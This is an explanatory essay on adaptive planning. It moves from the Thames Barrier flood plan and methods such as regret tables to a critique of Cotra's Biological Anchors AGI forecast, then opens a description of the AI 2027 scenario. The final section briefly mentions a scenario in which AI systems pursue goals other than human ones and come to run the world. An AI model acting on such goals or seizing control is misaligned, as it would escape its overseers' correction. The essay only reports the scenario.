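The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The indicators include sea level, storm tides, river flows, the condition of the walls, closures of the Barrier, and the number of people and homes at risk.

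*Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the Environment Agency's first full review, reported that sea level at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 but 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. The Agency then adopted the highest of the official British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea had risen only about 10 centimetres between 1990 and 2018. The remaining 105 centimetres would require an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year, more than three times the recent rate. The measurements were consistent with the high projection but could hardly confirm it, because most of the projected acceleration was still to come.

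The number of closures was even less informative. The Agency closed the Barrier 50 times in 2013–14 but no more than five times in most years, and by 2021 there was no statistically significant increase. Planners who reacted to the worst year would have been responding to random variation, but waiting for a clear trend might have delayed action too long.

The Agency used a simulation instead. James Brand of the Agency and the oceanographer Ivan Haigh describe it in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The program generates many possible futures from sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flows and the accuracy of tide forecasts, and counts the closures in each. The results helped persuade the Agency to raise the upstream walls 15 years earlier than planned. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes:

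| Decision or work | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's successor or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The plan's premises also included lead times, and the original ones were too short. The Agency moved the decision about the Barrier ten years earlier to allow more time for planning and approval, but kept the date for having the result in place. It also increased the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

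The Agency had favoured two options for the Barrier, but the review found their costs and benefits much closer to those of the others, so it reopened them all. To keep them open, the Agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses, in an area where land is in great demand. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* rates four of the options almost equal on costs and benefits. If that is right, choosing the wrong one of the four would cost little on current projections, but choosing too late could cost a great deal.

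The hydrologist Hannah Cloke makes a similar complaint in *Before the flood*, a press article from e-mc2.gr. She criticises the Agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and points out that London got its Barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials now expect to replace the Barrier between 2050 and 2060. IET's *Thames Barrier may need 20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the cost as at least £20 billion. According to RIA Novosti (2026), the unnamed officials said that heavy use had worn the gates faster and hindered repairs, and that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the 2050 deadline for raising the upstream walls. The higher walls are supposed to keep closures below the limit.

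The Agency's published date is still 2070. But if the officials are right and the work takes 30 years, the Agency has to choose by 2030 to have a replacement in 2060. To have one in 2050, it should have chosen in 2020. The problem is how the gates are ageing, which the Agency would have missed if it monitored only sea level. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, about half the Agency's planning figure.

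Setting a trigger does not secure the money to act on it, either. In *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* (2023), the Environment Agency acknowledged a gap between government funds and projected costs, and promised a strategy for closing it, including how to pay for a new barrier.

### Three methods for plans of this kind

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. A planner lists a plan's premises and looks for those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning some plausible event could break them. For each one, the planner chooses a signpost, an indicator that the premise is failing. The planner also looks for shaping actions, which help keep the premise true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

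One load-bearing premise of the Thames plan is that by 2040 the Agency will predict every high tide to within 20 centimetres. With less accurate forecasts, it would have to close the Barrier more often as a precaution, and so raise the upstream walls sooner. The premise is vulnerable because in the five years before the 2021 review the Agency achieved this accuracy for almost all tides, but not all. The signpost is the share of tides predicted to within 20 centimetres. Improving the forecasts would be a shaping action, and preparing to raise the walls early would be a hedge.

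The method suits AI policy well. For example, a plan to license large training runs depends on the premise that dangerous systems need a lot of compute. Algorithmic progress could make that premise false. A useful signpost would be the amount of compute developers need to match an older model's abilities. But Dewar's list of premises, like any other, will leave out those nobody thought of.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, described robust decision making, which relies more on computers. Analysts run a candidate plan through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of premises, calculate the plan's regret in each future, and look for what the bad cases have in common. They then change the plan to deal with those cases and test it again. They consider probabilities last, asking how likely the remaining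 bad cases would have to be for a different plan to be better. The computer can search far more futures than a two-by-two grid contains, but they all come from the same model, so none of them will include a relationship that the modellers left out.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues (2013) combined the Thames style of planning with signposts and hedges in a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they applied to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. They draw a plan like an underground railway map. Each action is a line that ends where the action stops meeting its goal, and planners have to change to another line before then. The map also shows which early actions rule out later ones. For example, if a council approves housing on the only good site for a new barrier, planners lose the option of building the barrier there.

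*Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London* compares such routes up to 2300. The most cost-effective robust route involves moving the Barrier 17 kilometres towards the sea if mean sea level rises 2 metres, whenever that happens.

### A regret table

A small table can show the central calculation in robust decision making. Suppose a government is preparing for AI progress that may be fast, steady or stalled. Under plan A, it prepares at full speed for very capable AI within a few years. Under plan B, it does little and spends the money elsewhere. Under plan C, it builds some capacity now and adds more in stages as triggers are reached. The payoffs are invented. The numbers in brackets show regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan in that column.

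| Plan | Fast | Steady | Stalled | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full speed | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| B: little | 1 (9) | 5 (1) | 9 (0) | 9 |
| C: staged | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | 6 (3) | 3 |

Plan C is best only in the steady future, but it is never more than 3 points behind the best plan. A government that wants to keep its largest regret small will choose C, and it doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to do so.

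Probabilities still matter, however. Let p be the probability of fast progress, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected values are:

A: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

B: p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 6p

C: 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p

A has a higher expected value than C when 2 + 8p is greater than 6 + 2p, that is, when p is above two thirds. B has a higher expected value than C when p is below one eighth. Two governments that put the probability of fast progress at 30 and 60 percent can therefore agree on C. But a government that puts it at 80 percent gives up expected value by choosing C, and would need a reason to do so, such as a strong aversion to the worst cases.

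Regret also depends on which plans are in the table. Suppose we add a risky plan D, with payoffs of −5, 0 and 16. The best result in the stalled future is now 16 instead of 9, so C's regret there rises from 3 to 10. B's largest regret is still 9, so B now looks more robust than C. D's largest regret is 15, so nobody following the rule would pick it, yet adding it changed the choice between B and C. Analysts who use regret should check that their result does not depend on an option nobody would take.

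### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, recommend something close to plan C. They want governments to use AGI forecasts to construct scenarios worth preparing for, rather than optimise around a single date. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how the expected path of AI would change with different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. Ministers can use the answers because governments influence these conditions.

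They separate policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on when AGI arrives. The first group includes hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems, tracking trends and setting up international forums. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it isn't.

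The downsides of acting early on AI are harder to agree on than the cost of a flood wall. Sarma and colleagues note that premature regulation can favour large companies and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Two governments could therefore accept the same forecasts and still enter very different values in the stalled column of a regret table.

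The review proposes one trigger for when AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and another for when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either event should prompt planners to revise the premises behind their longer-timeline scenarios, but not set off a fixed response. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such "trip wires" and point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy.

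That history is weak evidence against trip wires, because governments had mostly not tied any response to those milestones beforehand. It could equally be a reason to commit to responses in advance, as AI companies do to some extent with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A requirement only to reconsider is easy to meet without changing anything. But an automatic response to a badly chosen test could be worse than no response, and the review gives good reasons to distrust the tests.

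### When there is no time to respond

The main objection to this approach, which Sarma and colleagues raise themselves, is that AI may move too fast for anyone to observe a trigger and then act. If AGI arrives as soon as some laboratory leaders expect, many of the preparations in the review will not be ready. The review therefore recommends starting immediately and putting quick measures first.

The objection is stronger than that answer suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of AI research done by AI doubles every six months and that a new law takes two years to pass. A government that wants the law in force when the share reaches 50 percent would have to start two years earlier, when the share was about 3 percent and sceptics could reasonably doubt that there was a trend.

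In the regret table, the objection applies to the 8 points that plan C earns in the fast future, because C earns them only if the government has time to add the later stages. If the stages come too late and C earns 2 points there, its largest regret rises to 8. That is still slightly better than 9, so the regret rule still selects C. But C is then a poor compromise, because it no longer has the highest expected value at any probability of fast progress. B has the highest expected value when that probability is below about 36 percent, and A has the highest when it is above.

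A government can shorten the lead time by doing the slow work early. The Environment Agency plans to secure land by 2050 for a new barrier, long before it would finish building one, because obtaining land takes years and would otherwise delay everything else. For AI, the slow work includes passing laws that grant emergency powers, arranging access to unreleased models and training people to test them. The review argues that governments can wait for signs of unemployment before spending on a large scale, but that they need years to build the benefit and retraining systems that would distribute the money. This preparation costs less than plan A and makes plan C faster, though it will not help if the critical changes come within months.

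### Why sea level is easier to watch

Sea level is hard to forecast. The Met Office and Bristol study includes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which unstable ice sheets raise it by more than 15 metres by 2300. But the gauge at Southend has measured sea level for over a century, and engineers can calculate from it which walls will fail. They derived the limit of 50 closures from how much maintenance the gates need. Sarma and colleagues do not derive their figure of 50 percent of AI research from anything comparable, and people could disagree about when a system has "substantially" automated a task.

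AI benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the level of human experts. After that, the leading models had similar scores, and the test could no longer show much progress. Scores also change too quickly for the review to stay current throughout. One chapter puts AI well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while another reports that a Google model scored roughly 85 percent on it in February 2026.

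Unlike tide levels, test scores can also rise without any gain in ability, because developers can train a model to do well on a test or let the test questions into its training data. Forecasts of AI can affect its development by attracting money and talent or by prompting regulation, whereas London's flood plan has no noticeable effect on the sea. The Agency can read its own gauges, but the best evidence of how far AI is automating AI research is inside the AI companies, which have commercial reasons not to share it.

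Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment among the most robust signals, and specific dates for AGI among the least robust. Compute is probably the closest thing AI has to a tide gauge, because chips and data centres are physical objects that outsiders can at least partly count. But compute is necessary, not sufficient, for AI progress, so a forecaster who relies on it also needs a model of how much ability a given amount of compute will produce.

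## Forecasting AI from compute: the Biological Anchors model and its premises

To estimate when AGI will arrive from a count of chips, a forecaster needs to know how much compute AGI takes and when somebody will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated both. When she released the work in a post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her model is called Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors, because she estimated the compute needed by comparison with brains and evolution. Its median date was about 2050. By early 2026 most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and some had gone back to find out which of her premises had failed.

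Cotra defined "transformative AI" as a model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked the narrower question of when some AI project could afford to train such a model by scaling up 2020 methods. She assumed that prices, spending and algorithms would follow a business-as-usual course, and she left out outside events that might halt research. Her result is therefore a conditional forecast, though she also thought it reasonable to read it as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive.

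### How much compute a mind might take

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has several defensible answers. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets them out with the weight she gave each:

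| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like network, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
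| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

The evolution figure assumes that the average ancestor's nervous system did as much computing as a nematode worm's, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. The lifetime figure is based on a single brain. Cotra gave it little weight, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

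The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they come from a multiplication:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computation per subjective second as a brain. She estimated the number of examples from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance. The last factor, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The effect is clear at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months to show when it is learning to run a research project. The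 plausible range runs from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in her forecast.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra then projected three trends. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the richest country's GDP, a share based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

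As the three trends continue, a developer can afford more of the range in the table. The model's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weight on the part of the range a developer can afford that year. It came to about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

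Cotra's forecast was early for a quantitative model, though it looks late today. Epoch AI later compared it with four other quantitative models, which gave a probability of between 8 and 25 percent that transformative AI would arrive by 2050. Some forecasts based on judgement were earlier than Cotra's. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of 2039, and the forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043. A 2022 survey of AI researchers had a later median than Cotra's model, at 2059.

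### What Cotra changed, and when

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to about 2040. The probability by 2030 rose to 15 percent, and the probability by 2036 rose from 15 to 35 percent. These figures reflected Cotra's overall views and did not come from rerunning the model, but most of the reasons for the change correspond to one of the model's premises.

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered her threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because that would soon produce systems that could do the rest. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so the model could be smaller. Cotra also dropped the requirement that the first transformative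 systems learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been the main reason to expect long horizons. She now gave explicit weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

Cotra also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. It had been too low by a factor of nearly ten, equal to about eight years of falling prices at her assumed rate. She no longer wanted to treat research as a trend that continues by itself. If AI products make money, companies will invest more in chips and algorithms, and AI may take over part of the research. Tom Davidson built this feedback into a successor model in 2023, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

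The trend in algorithmic efficiency got less attention. A commenter on the 2022 post had heard that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year, and asked whether Cotra still assumed it doubled every two and a half years.

By January 2026 she gave near-full automation of AI research a 10 percent chance of happening that year, according to a summary of her predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The 2020 model had given transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031. Even so, less than two months later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

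### The inputs against the record

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviewed the model's inputs using data from the research group Epoch AI that earlier forecasters lacked. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of compute, so in 2020 she more or less foresaw the construction of giant data centres. She had ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. Her large error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, when it actually improved by about 200 percent.

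Most of Cotra's evidence on algorithmic progress came from one paper. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for a transformative model. Later research supported an adjustment in the opposite direction. Measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and AlexNet's task was an easy one on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

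The unadjusted figure would also have been far too low, since halving every 16 months is growth of about 68 percent a year, so the adjustment was not the main problem. The same research suggests treating the new figure with care, because a rate that depends so much on the task could change again as the tasks change.

### How the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date

Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. After dividing out the algorithmic part, the assumed growth in real compute is about 2.8 times a year and the observed growth is about 3.6 times.

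Suppose that transformative AI takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is the median for the medium-horizon anchor, and if the weights in the anchor table are added from the top, the halfway point falls in that row. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. If it grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is:

years = log(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log(g)

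| Real compute, yearly growth | Algorithmic efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years from 2020 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 20.6 | 2041 |
| 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 17.1 | 2037 |
| 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 12.4 | 2032 |
| 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 11.1 | 2031 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone brings the date forward by eight years, and correcting real compute alone by less than four. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave weight to much higher anchors.)

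Her limits on efficiency gains also affect the forecast date. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed a total gain of a thousandfold by 2100. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would have reached that limit by 2026. If the gains then stopped, the remaining growth would have to come from real compute, and the date would be 2035 instead of 2031.

By comparison, the anchors have a modest effect on the forecast date. A tenfold error in the estimate of compute needed shifts the date by less than two years at the old growth rate and about one year at the new one. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor would hardly have changed the model's result.

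Marius Hobbhahn drew attention to the algorithmic input well before these reviews. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he changed the inputs and found that the most likely arrival period was 2025 to 2040. He also objected that Cotra had used single fixed values for core variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the table of arrival dates, raising that rate alone to 3.0 gives 2032. If Cotra had allowed for any rate between 1.3 and 3.0, the early 2030s would have been an ordinary possibility in the model. Instead, it assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers typical.

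### Whether the rerun vindicates the model

*Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox's review of Davidson's model, replaced the old inputs with Epoch AI's and estimated that AI able to automate the whole economy would arrive in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the structure was sound and that one input made the forecast badly wrong. If he is right, nearly all of the forecast's error was premise error, in the sense used earlier for climate models.

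There are two problems with this. First, Crox changed more than the growth rates. He judged from tests and surveys that AI could already do something like 1 to 10 percent of the tasks in AI research, so he also lowered the amount of compute that the model required for AGI. Second, the outcome isn't known yet. Hausfather and colleagues could compare climate models with measured temperatures, but the corrected model here has only been compared with forecasters' current beliefs, which are partly based on the same compute data. Sarma and colleagues ask for independent institutions to test such models against outcomes as they come in, and it would be sensible to start with intermediate outcomes.

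The anchors themselves are also disputed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that estimating the compute required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. As a rough check, if effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, the largest runs at the end of 2026 are equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, which therefore looks too low, but is below all the others. The same growth would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029. If transformative AI comes before then, the critic is right that Cotra's estimates were mostly too high, but they will have been surprisingly good if it comes in the early 2030s.

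### Changes the model had no place for

In late 2024, developers began to rely heavily on two methods other than enlarging the initial training run. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is letting the finished model reason at length before it answers.

Cotra's model can accommodate reinforcement learning, which uses training compute, and a better way of using that compute counts as algorithmic progress. Long tasks take more compute to train on, as she predicted, because the model gets its feedback only at the end. Longer reasoning is harder to accommodate. The same trained model can fail a problem after a few seconds of computation and solve it after an hour, so no single quantity of training compute separates systems that can do a job from those that can't. Cotra's model also omitted the cost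 of running the many copies that a transformation of the economy would need.

Alexander thinks the change is probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve powers of ten. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* likewise lists, among the evidence that moved forecasts, that scaling up reasoning mattered less than people had believed. That seems right for the forecast date, but it is less reassuring for a regulator whose rules apply above a threshold of training compute, since a developer can now make a model more capable after training.

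Two of the model's inputs, the rate of algorithmic progress and the 2020 price of compute, were wrong, but anyone with the spreadsheet could replace them. The model also left out the length of training runs, which can easily be added to the existing multiplication. Accounting for reasoning after training and for AI that speeds up its own development required a different model. That speedup had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026, so it explains little of the error so far, but it could explain much of the future error.

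### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He compared Cotra to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines between 2010 and 2020. Yudkowsky argued that even if Moravec was right about the biology, he did not know that future engineers could build a mind with that much computation. In Yudkowsky's view, brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He expected AGI to come from some method that Cotra's parameters did not describe, and probably well before 2050, because researchers would look for other methods before the known one became affordable. He suspected that GPT-3's architecture,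 if only scaled up, would level off at about the ability one might expect of GPT-4.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, conceded much of this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) he wrote that the model acts as if developers will build transformative AI by brute trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. It also treats compute as the only serious obstacle, when suitable training data might be just as hard to get. He contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. (An early reader of the draft had praised it for being to AI what climate models are to the climate.)

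Karnofsky thinks the model can set limits on when transformative AI is likely to arrive. By 2060, developers could afford almost absurdly large training runs and would have had 40 years to find cheaper methods. By 2100, they could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution. He would therefore be somewhat surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and more surprised if it had not by 2100. He put its probability at at least 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2060, and two in three by 2100.

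This argument answers Yudkowsky's objection for late dates. If an expensive method would work, it sets an upper limit on how long AI will take to arrive, and a better method would only shorten that time. Faster algorithmic progress also strengthens the argument. The argument doesn't hold if the expensive method fails for some reason other than cost, or if governments forbid it, but Karnofsky never claimed it was certain.

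He also used the model to argue against early dates, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent. This argument fails because estimating when one route becomes affordable doesn't show that nobody will find a quicker one. Many informed people now put the chance above 50 percent, and they only need to assume a different rate of algorithmic progress to do so. A government that treated 2036 as an optimistic date would have made its plans for the wrong decade.

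Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. By 2026 deep learning had neither levelled off where he suspected it would nor been replaced by a new paradigm, and Alexander regards Cotra's bet on smooth, measurable progress as mostly successful. But Yudkowsky was right that the timelines were too long, and later modellers have come to share his low opinion of the anchors. For instance, the AI Futures Model, from the team behind AI 2027, estimates the compute required from measurements of what AI can already do (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

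### Algorithmic progress since DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, not counting earlier research and experiments. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

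Part of DeepSeek's saving came from the existing trend in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a company that matches a rival's model a year later needs a third of the compute. In Cotra's model, better algorithms multiply the value of chips instead of replacing them, which fits the fact that developers kept building data centres afterwards. DeepSeek had also trained on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, so its engineers had a strong reason to economise. This is some evidence that a chip shortage can speed up algorithmic progress.

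Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This figure should not replace the 3 in the arrival table, where it would give a date of 2027. It measures what users pay for answers, and it already includes cheaper hardware, which the table counts under real compute. Developers can also make an existing ability cheap by training a small model on a large one's answers, but this does not make the first system with a new ability equally cheap to train.

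The other recent measure doesn't use compute. METR, an independent evaluator where Cotra now works, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If horizons keep doubling at this rate, they will reach a working month of 167 hours in about ten months and a working year of 2,000 hours in under two years.

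Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback in training, is easy to confuse with METR's, which is how long a task the trained model can do. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor can be ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the world, but this treats Cotra's horizon as task length. Systems trained mainly to predict the next word, with immediate feedback, now complete tasks that take a person days. If anything, this suggests that long tasks do not require the most compute-intensive kind of training, which favours the lower anchors.

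With METR's measure, forecasters don't have to estimate how much ability a given amount of compute produces, but the measure doesn't show when growth in the inputs is about to slow. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that the factors behind it will continue, and growth in compute is a large part of them.

### Money, power, chips and licences

Real compute can't grow 3.6-fold a year for long. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion, the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and runs do not get longer. Its developer would then have to spend 2.7 times as much each year as the year before, and would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion, in less than six years.

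AI companies have so far earned more from customers than forecasters expected. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 forecasters, most of whom expected very rapid progress, predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue still has to keep growing at a similar pace to pay for the next round of data centres. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

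Electricity is a similar constraint. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year (an invented figure), sustaining the same growth in compute takes about 2.6 times as much power each year as the year before. A site that uses 100 megawatts would need a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, within two and a half years, and ten gigawatts within five.

The arrival dates can be recalculated for a world in which one of these limits takes hold. Suppose growth continues at 10.7 times a year until 2030, and growth in real compute then drops to 1.4 times:

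| From 2030 | Needs 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | Needs 10³⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| No limit takes hold | 2031 | 2034 |
| Compute slows, algorithms continue at 3.0× | 2032 | 2036 |
| Compute slows, and algorithms slow to 1.3× | 2035 | 2044 |

The bottom row matters because the two premises may fail together. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and large experiments need chips. If compute runs short, algorithmic progress could slow as well, though DeepSeek's example suggests that scarcity also pushes developers to use compute more efficiently. Which effect is stronger changes the forecast by eight years if AGI takes 10³⁷ FLOP, but matters little if AGI is nearly within reach in 2030.

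Governments can also cut off compute directly. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not import. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026).

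The rule hardly affects Cotra's date, because she asked when any project in the world could afford the training run, and the leading American companies keep their chips. But access to chips is one of the main premises of any forecast of when China will have AGI, or how far behind it will be.

A limit on the leading companies would affect the forecast differently. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that chip factories are few, expensive and easy for governments to control. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, the commenter argued, every forecast that assumed no such intervention would look bad in hindsight for having left out the most important factor. Such a forecast would not be misleading if the forecaster had stated that assumption. Cotra stated it, but most people who repeated the 2050 date left it out.

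## AI 2027: one detailed scenario offered as a forecast

Cotra's model gives a date for transformative AI but no account of the events leading up to it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *AI 2027*, which narrates the coming years, often month by month, from unreliable coding assistants to machines that run the world. It follows a single storyline until shortly before the end, whereas Shell's planners had offered managers several futures without assigning them probabilities. The authors called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

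### Writing the scenario

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster, started a first version in early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

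In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains how the AI 2027 team chose the scenario's events. They went with what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as timing and whether AI would share human goals, but made themselves pick something specific for the details, even if it was improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the goals the AI has in the story.

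Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the scenario unrealistically uneventful. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. Lifland thinks the team probably still included too few surprises.

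### From coding agents to automated research

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. Each system helps to produce a better one:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | Algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a capable coder that needs close supervision | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best research engineers | 3 times |
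| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | About 50 times |

A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of its best engineer, each working at 30 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that this makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because researchers also have to choose good experiments and find the chips to run them. By September AI is better at choosing experiments too, and chips are the remaining limit.

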